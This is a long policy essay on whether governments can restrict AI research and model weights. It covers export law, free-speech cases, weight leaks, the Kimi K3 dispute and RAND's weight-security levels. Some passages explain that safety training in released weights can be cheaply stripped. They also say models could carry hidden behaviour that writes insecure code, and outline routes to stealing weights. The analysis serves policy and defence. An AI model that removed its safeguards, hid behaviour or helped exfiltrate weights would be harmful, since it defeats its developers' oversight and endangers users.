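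It did accept that some university research might need limits short of classification, but only if the research met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between the science and its application. It had to have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States also had to be the only source of the information, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

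Today's AI research easily meets the first condition, as the quick adoption of GRPO showed. It arguably meets the second and third, with China in place of the Soviet Union. But most of it fails the fourth, because Chinese laboratories also publish advanced methods, including GRPO. Under the panel's standard, a case for restriction would have to concern a particular method that only American or allied laboratories had.

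In September 1985 President Reagan turned the panel's general approach into policy with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, the government was to classify it. Agencies could not impose other restrictions unless a statute provided for them, so officials without such a statute could no longer tell a university that its unclassified research was too sensitive to discuss with foreigners.

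The directive appears to still be in force. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department did so in 2010. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory still cites it when explaining the exclusion to its researchers. Any president could revoke it, but section 734.8 would stay the same unless BIS also amended it.

Recent pressure has focused more on who takes part in research than on what they publish. AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department is tightening limits on its fundamental research with certain foreign entities and increasing its security reviews. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for protecting sensitive research without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation", which is similar to the Corson panel's reasoning.

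### The hydrogen bomb article

NSDD-189 limits what the executive branch may do with government-funded research. Private researchers and publishers rely more on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and the press. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

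Eight years later the government tried again, in *United States v. The Progressive*. The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without access to secret documents. But the Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen.

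In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would enable a reader to build one at home. If he wrongly allowed publication and nuclear war followed, he wrote, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and were not covered by such a specific statute.

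While the magazine appealed, the secret information appeared elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials, who had declassified it by mistake, removed it. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article that November.

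The appeal court never decided whether Warren had been right, so the case is weak authority for banning anything else. It also involved an unusual statute that made information secret from birth. No law does this for AI research, and the president's general rules on classification cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Mark and Scher (2025) call government classification of AI research "a classic prior restraint" in *Governing AI R&D*. A government that wanted to stop a private laboratory from publishing a training algorithm would therefore need new legislation, and would then have to persuade judges that the danger was comparable to the hydrogen bomb's.

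### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. Until 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a weapon, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

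The rules treated printed code more leniently than the same code on a disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, took the matter to court. He had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code and a paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused permission for both. A district court ruled that both were speech, and said the same of machine-readable object code. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel also sided with Bernstein, but limited its ruling to source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific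 ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which by then controlled encryption exports, told him that he could export the programs in a printed textbook chapter but not in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed with Junger that source code is protected speech. But it also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny, which means that it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.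 A year later, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a ban on distributing it.

The judges found that something can be speech even if it is code. A government can still restrict code because of what the code does when it runs. Rozenshtein argues that the slogan "code is speech" therefore overstates what the judges decided.

The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, partly because American software companies were losing business to foreign ones. The EAR no longer covers published encryption source code, although a developer who uses non-standard encryption, such as a secret method of its own, must still notify BIS and the National Security Agency. According to the eCFR, ready-to-run encryption programs are exempt only if their source code is public and meets the same requirements.

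### Are weights speech?

No U.S. appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. If they count as pure speech, the government would normally have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which means showing that it has a compelling need and no less restrictive way of meeting it. If they count as code with a practical function, intermediate scrutiny is more likely. If they are not speech, the First Amendment gives developers little protection.

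In 2024 Paradis argued in Lawfare that language models have a clear claim to the strongest protection because they are models of expressive activity, built out of human language, though he admitted the point was contestable. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases his argument on what models produce. People have a right to receive information whatever its source, and in Barthold's view developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. This argument covers a model's answers better than its weights, because a law could restrict downloads of the weights and still leave everyone free to read the answers.

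Rozenshtein makes the opposing case in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article about a Californian bill. He argues that because humans don't write weights and can't read them, weights are very unlikely to convey a particular message that a reader would understand, which is the Supreme Court's usual test for treating conduct as speech. He compares the source code of a toy model, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, with its weights, which mean nothing even to an expert. Because people use weights to make a computer do something, he considers them closer to object code.

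Rozenshtein argues that weights don't qualify as speech just by telling an engineer a lot about the model, even if sharing them is the most precise way to communicate that information. He uses the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Handing it to someone is the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Almost anything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, courts could not distinguish speech from conduct.

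Scientific data is harder to distinguish from weights, because raw seismograph readings are also unreadable and may still be protected. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run the model, not to describe the world. That is true of most downloads, but researchers also publish weights so others can check their results or examine how a model works. A ban without an exception for this would restrict scientific communication.

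Rozenshtein also concedes that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. He thought this unlikely in 2024 because most people used models over the internet and did not need the weights. That reasoning is weaker now that many more Americans run open-weight models themselves. Still, his argument seems right in general. A developer who posts a large model with no paper or explanation is mostly distributing a tool, and the First Amendment should not protect that as much as a paper about how to build the model.

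The most relevant recent ruling concerns files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged New Jersey's restrictions on them and argued that all computer code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) rejected that argument for a unanimous Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the court accepted that some code is protected and set out a five-factor test for deciding which. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the company lost because it had not presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive. A developer of open-weight models would probably face the same difficulty if other courts adopted this approach. But in August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether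 code that communicates is protected "without more", pointing out that appeal courts disagree.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in October, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, although he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The best-known protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor who wants to ban a film must act quickly, go to court and prove that the ban is justified, and the court must rule promptly. In later cases the Court also required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission for whatever they dislike.

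Export licensing offers much less protection. Applicants must wait for permission, normally for up to 90 days, and Congress has exempted most licensing decisions from the ordinary law on court review. The Ninth Circuit panel ruled against encryption licensing largely because the system lacked the *Freedman* protections. A licensing system for weights that included them would be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights were speech. But the government would then have to prove within weeks that a model was dangerous, perhaps with secret evidence, before anyone outside the company had used it much.

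### Stopping a release and restricting what is already public

A government can be allowed to stop a first publication and still be unable to usefully restrict information that is already public. The order in the Progressive case kept Morland's article out of the magazine for six months. Whether or not the order was lawful, it became useless once a newspaper had printed much the same information.

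Stopping publication is hard to justify legally for research papers but may be easier for weights. Under Rozenshtein's argument, the government would be fairly free to require a licence before a developer released a dangerous model. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less confident and sees only "a narrow path" through the Supreme Court's recent rulings. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected but still class limits on open release as a prior restraint.

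Neither side's legal argument would recover a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other points. The encryption controls could still affect companies long after the methods were public. In the 1990s, American browsers for foreign customers used keys so short that a researcher in France broke one in about eight days. As a result, many ordinary users abroad had weaker protection, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could get PGP.

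Whether a restriction would work also affects whether it is legal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires regulators who want to control an emerging technology to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) concludes from these factors that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Courts usually defer to the government on such judgements, but less so in free-speech cases. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its rule will directly and materially reduce the harm. This would be hard to show for a restriction on an American model if people could download an equally capable Chinese one.

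## Weights that have been released

Once a developer puts a model online, restricting it means controlling a file that anyone can copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Developers often store the weights in even less space. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per weight. Copying it over the same connection would take about three and a half hours.

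Anyone who has the file can pass it on. If every holder makes one new copy every 2.2 hours, a one-terabyte file becomes 1,024 files in 22 hours. To undo the release, the developer would have to find and delete all of them, including those on offline drives. Deleting 99 per cent of a thousand copies would leave ten, and any one of those could be copied again.

People also modify the models they download and post the results. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Deleting the original Qwen models would leave these derivatives in place, and most of them can do much of what the originals can.

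### The LLaMA leak

Meta was the first large company to try to get a leaked language model back. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted them as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a torrent also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can copy in about 17 minutes.

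Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The sites removed some copies, and GitHub took down a popular program for downloading the weights, but the torrent kept working. Within days of the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

Meta's takedown requests made the weights harder to find and reminded companies that they could be sued for building a product on LLaMA. But the requests could only affect people who respected Meta's copyright or used websites that complied. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, which left little reason to look for copies of the first.

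### What it takes to run a model

Someone who has downloaded a terabyte of weights still needs chips to run them. The weights have to be held in the chips' own memory, because reading them from a disk for every word would be far too slow. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. H100s usually come in servers of eight, which makes the practical minimum 16. The spare memory holds the text the model is working on. Kimi K3 would need 20 H100s for its weights alone, or 24 if they come in full servers.

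Many organisations can afford that. At $2 per chip per hour, a price DeepSeek used in 2025 to estimate its own costs, 24 chips would cost $48 an hour to rent. Buying the equipment is harder to afford. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

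Running a model for a large number of users takes far more chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of its online service, which ran a model with 671 billion weights. The service used about 1,800 chips on average and produced 168 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), or roughly 1,070 tokens per chip per second. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second would use about a twentieth of a chip's capacity, so a thousand agents would need about 50 chips and a million agents about 47,000. The number of chips needed would be lower with newer chips and higher with larger models.

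Moonshot, which had Kimi K3's weights before anyone else, ran into this limit itself. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

A shortage of chips would hardly hinder a criminal who wants one copy of a model to help break into a bank, but it would seriously hinder a government that wants a million agents doing research or looking for weaknesses in foreign networks.

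### Why the safeguards don't hold

A company that sells access to a closed-weight model can limit misuse in several ways. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that filter questions and answers, and monitor for and close the accounts of customers who keep trying to get around these safeguards. When a company releases the weights, only the refusal training carries over. The people who download the model decide whether to run the filters, and the company can't monitor them or cut off their access.

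The training is also easy to undo. It usually teaches a model to refuse certain requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. Both the habit of refusing and the knowledge are in the weights, and whoever holds the weights can train them further. Weakening the habit takes much less work than creating the knowledge did. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing. (Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal.)

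If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone replace the old one. Its only remaining control is the licence, in which users promise not to do certain things. The developer can sue a company that breaks this promise, but only if it finds out and a court has power over the company, so the licence does little to deter a foreign army.

### ChatBIT

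Llama's licence prohibited military use. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers nevertheless published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama 2. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention that November.

The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions to help commanders make decisions. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 26 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H100.

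According to Reuters, the researchers found that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. They didn't explain how they measured this or whether the army was using the chatbot. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training and questioned what the project had achieved. A set that small can teach a model the vocabulary and format of military questions, but it is unlikely to improve its reasoning much.

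ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence won't stop a foreign military from using released weights. Meta could do nothing beyond calling the use unauthorised. But ChatBIT does little to show that Llama gave China's armed forces something they would otherwise have lacked, because the researchers could have built their chatbot on a Qwen model of about the same size, which Alibaba had released in September 2023, nine months before the paper.

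### Old models lose value

Meta also dismissed the version of Llama in question as outdated. It had a point, because released weights stay the same while newer models improve. Few people who can download Kimi K3 would choose the LLaMA that leaked in 2023. An army or company that relies on released weights has to wait for the next release or learn to train its own models. A developer that publishes a model therefore mostly gives up its lead with that one model, plus whatever rivals can learn by studying the weights.

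Someone who wants to do harm only needs a model that is good enough for the job. A model that can find a weakness in a bank's software in 2026 will still be able to find it in 2028 if the bank hasn't fixed it. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release.

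The committee also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports attributed them to an attacker who used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Such a tool can use either downloaded weights or a developer's online service. If the attacker used DeepSeek's service, the company could close the account, but it could not shut off a downloaded copy.

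Even this kind of danger fades somewhat as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same weaknesses. Banks can do this fairly quickly, but a water company with twenty-year-old control software may take much longer.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 turned these concerns into a political dispute. Moonshot unveiled the model in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of written answers, and cost about 40 per cent less. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, warned against responding with "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria,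 fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

Others in the government wanted to act. On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, which Moonshot denied. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions or placement on the Entity List if the government confirmed theft, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open Sources Kimi K3 as US China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026). Lawfare noted that the administration was also reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

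Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Dell, published an open letter on 24 July against broad restrictions on open models. They argued that such models help security, innovation and technological independence, and asked for targeted rules instead. Four days later the letter had 132 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies separately opposed sanctions. Moonshot released the weights on schedule on 27 July, so by the end of the month any restriction would have applied to a model that people had already downloaded.

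Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government shouldn't ban models just because their weights are open. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to limit exports of advanced chips to China, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

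Huang and Amodei differ most over what happens when a model is dangerous. Huang says open models strengthen cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Amodei doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to a model helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

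Both have money at stake. GZERO Media's *Open vs closed* points out that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that K3 undercuts. K3 was a poor test of their disagreement, because American and British government evaluators judged that recent Chinese models lagged well behind in offensive cyber skills. Zhipu's September model was a better test. If it is about as good as Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, and anyone can remove its safeguards cheaply, Amodei's worry is hard to dismiss. But his proposed tests would bind a Chinese developer only if Beijing adopted them too.

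China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusation and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries, according to CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The White House completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models, but nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objected that the scheme apparently excludes open models, so even the most capable could reach American users without independent review.

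By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). A week later, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

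### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three used Chinese open-weight models, mainly because the models were cheap, good and easy to adapt.

Airbnb uses a customised Qwen model for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another model summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.

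Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. They were more worried about dependence on the models, which they compared to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it.

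The comparison with Huawei is only partly fair. A Huawei transmitter needs parts and software updates from Huawei, but Airbnb's Qwen models will keep running even if Alibaba stops supporting them. The committees' concern about hidden behaviour is better founded. A developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests might not detect it. Models are also harder to trace than transmitters, since a company can adapt and rename a model before selling it as part of another product.

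*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' twelve recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees chose to restrict particular uses because the models themselves cannot be recalled.

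### What controls can still reach

If controls have to work at other points, as Khawam argues, the possibilities include hosting, chips, technical services, government purchases and named users.

**Hosting.** The government could make American cloud companies liable for hosting K3. Many customers would then choose another model, because most businesses would rather rent a large model than run three servers of their own. The measure would work quickly because a few companies dominate the market, and it would not require a search for copies. But it would mainly affect American users and foreign customers of American clouds. A Chinese laboratory could still host K3 at home, and a criminal could run it on rented chips in a country with little oversight. A hosting rule would therefore address concerns about American dependence much better than it would prevent Chinese military use.

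Chip controls affect every model a buyer might run, including those it has already downloaded. On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced a rule that closed one loophole in the existing controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Officials have some chance of noticing 47,000 chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, but little chance of noticing 24. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a rival uses a released model, but they can't prevent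 its use entirely.

American companies also help customers adapt models, connect them to other software and keep them running. The American ban on helping foreign weapons programmes already covers many of these services. The ban probably matters most for countries with few AI engineers of their own. The ChatBIT researchers did not need Meta's engineers, and China has plenty of people who can do the same work.

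A government can bar products that contain certain models in its purchasing contracts, without proving that the models are dangerous. Axios reported in August that officials were treating limits on Chinese models as a separate matter of access and procurement. Contractors would have good reason to comply, since they could lose the business, but it can be hard for them to know which models their software contains. Spending records won't reveal a model that a supplier downloaded free, and the supplier may not know which model its own supplier adapted. A list of components would help if companies filled it in honestly. Procurement rules protect the government as a buyer but don't make the model any less available to others.

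The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, and an American who downloads free weights sends the company almost nothing. Press reports in July therefore overstated the list's effect when they described it as a way of cutting Americans off from Chinese models. Zhipu was on the list when it released a model that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found in September to be better at cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model. Being on the list can still make it harder for a company to get American chips and software for its next model.

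Treasury sanctions could go further because they can forbid Americans to have any dealings with a company. They would stop payments for Moonshot's online service, but Airbnb and DoorDash weren't paying for the weights they used. American sanctions law also exempts most "informational materials", and a user could argue that freely released weights qualify.

The US government could instead require licences for American open releases, which would make developers check who was downloading their models. A contributor to Just Security argues that this would destroy what makes such models open and hold back American developers, while doing little about foreign risks. That seems right for any American model no better than K3 and Qwen, which anyone can already download. It is less convincing for a model with a dangerous capability that no public model has yet, because delaying its release would withhold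 that capability.

### Beijing's own debate

Whether such models keep appearing depends largely on the Chinese government. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips. Moonshot couldn't serve all its customers, but once it released K3, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Releasing weights also improves developers' reputations and helps them attract investors and staff. However, some developers have begun to ask large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

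In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of releasing weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness with security and control.

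Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models. The state already checks internet users' identities and watches the large platforms, so a dissident with a powerful chatbot would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. He thinks fear of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to lead to restrictions. When he wrote in August, officials had evidently not thought K3 dangerous enough to stop. Zhipu's September model may have made them more concerned.

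In June, before K3 appeared, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, Reuters reported. Knobloch adds in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* that the limits might apply only to future models, and that participants also discussed making it a crime to leak or steal AI technology. In Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), analysts suggest that Beijing wanted a power like the one Washington was acquiring over models such as Mythos.

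Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-level system in May. A developer would only have to notify the authorities before releasing a simple open model. An advanced model would need a security review, and the most capable models would stay unpublished or be available only inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, which suggests that officials were taking the idea seriously, though publication doesn't make it government policy.

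On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal was part of a wider revision that would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the AI controls as aimed at the most capable models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The public had until 15 November to comment.

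The Chinese draft covers models that a company installs on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or other online services. In June the American government had taken nearly the opposite approach in its letter to Anthropic, which treated online access as an export. The distinction in the Chinese draft makes sense for a government that wants to keep control of its technology. But it offers less protection against misuse, because a foreign hacker can do a lot of damage through an online service before the company notices.

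Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the government published the draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October, less than a week later, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. This speed suggests that Beijing was not yet trying to stop such releases.

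If Beijing ever restricts the release of model weights, it will face fewer legal obstacles than Washington, since no Chinese court is likely to protect a developer's right to publish. Models already released would stay in use around the world. Airbnb, for example, could keep its Qwen assistant running for years, but Alibaba would not supply a better version, and rivals that had moved to newer models would soon offer their customers better assistants.

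## How unreleased models leak

Alibaba and Moonshot publish model weights, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. An outsider can try to steal those weights, which would provide the whole model. An outsider can also pay for access and train another model on the answers, which reproduces some of the original's abilities. A developer can secure the weights, but it has to send customers answers to earn money.

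In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, somebody passed on a copy that the developer had given out, so nobody had to break in. This short list is weak evidence that laboratories are secure, because spies have no reason to publish what they steal. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-funded states.

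### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also ranked attackers by the people, time and money they can devote to one operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each rank:

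| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
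| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

SL2 is mostly standard practice, such as encrypting the weights and keeping them off laptops, and it offers little protection against a company's own staff. At SL3 the company has to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights directly, and let everyone else use them only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4 it builds the most important protections into hardware instead of software, including a limit on how fast data can leave.

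Such a limit works because the weights are so large. A terabyte takes 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit per second, but three months at one megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought a limit would be very effective and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it would be useless and harmful. The effect depends largely on where the company applies the limit. DeepSeek's service sent out roughly 670 gigabytes of text on the day for which it published figures, assuming four bytes per token. The model is about the same size at one byte per weight, so a limit on the whole service could hardly stop a thief without also stopping customers. But the average eight-chip server sent only about three gigabytes that day, so a limit on each server would make a thief wait for months.

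The experts disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some believed SL3 would be enough to stop anybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Outsiders can't easily tell which security level a laboratory has reached. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because the laboratories' levels are not public. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4 against threats such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but it did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. This level of protection is roughly SL3. Companies have good reason not to disclose their weaknesses, but their secrecy means that a government restricting exports of a model cannot assume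 the model is safe from foreign spies.

### What the top level would cost

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March draft from a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from the leading laboratories. It proposes that a laboratory develop its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, where only code that the laboratory had tested and signed could run. Anything too large for the narrow outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. Staff would need extensive vetting to enter sensitive areas unescorted, and would work there in pairs.

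These rules would slow research down. An engineer who wanted to try a small change to the code that runs a model would have to wait for testing and approval. Training one model across several distant data centres might become impossible, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead synchronise once a day, using drives carried between them. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made safe enough to make this unnecessary.

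The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It argues that they have to start preparing now, because constructing suitable buildings and adding security features to chips both take years. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the computer around them for some of their protection, and commercial chip security generally does not protect against an attacker with physical access.

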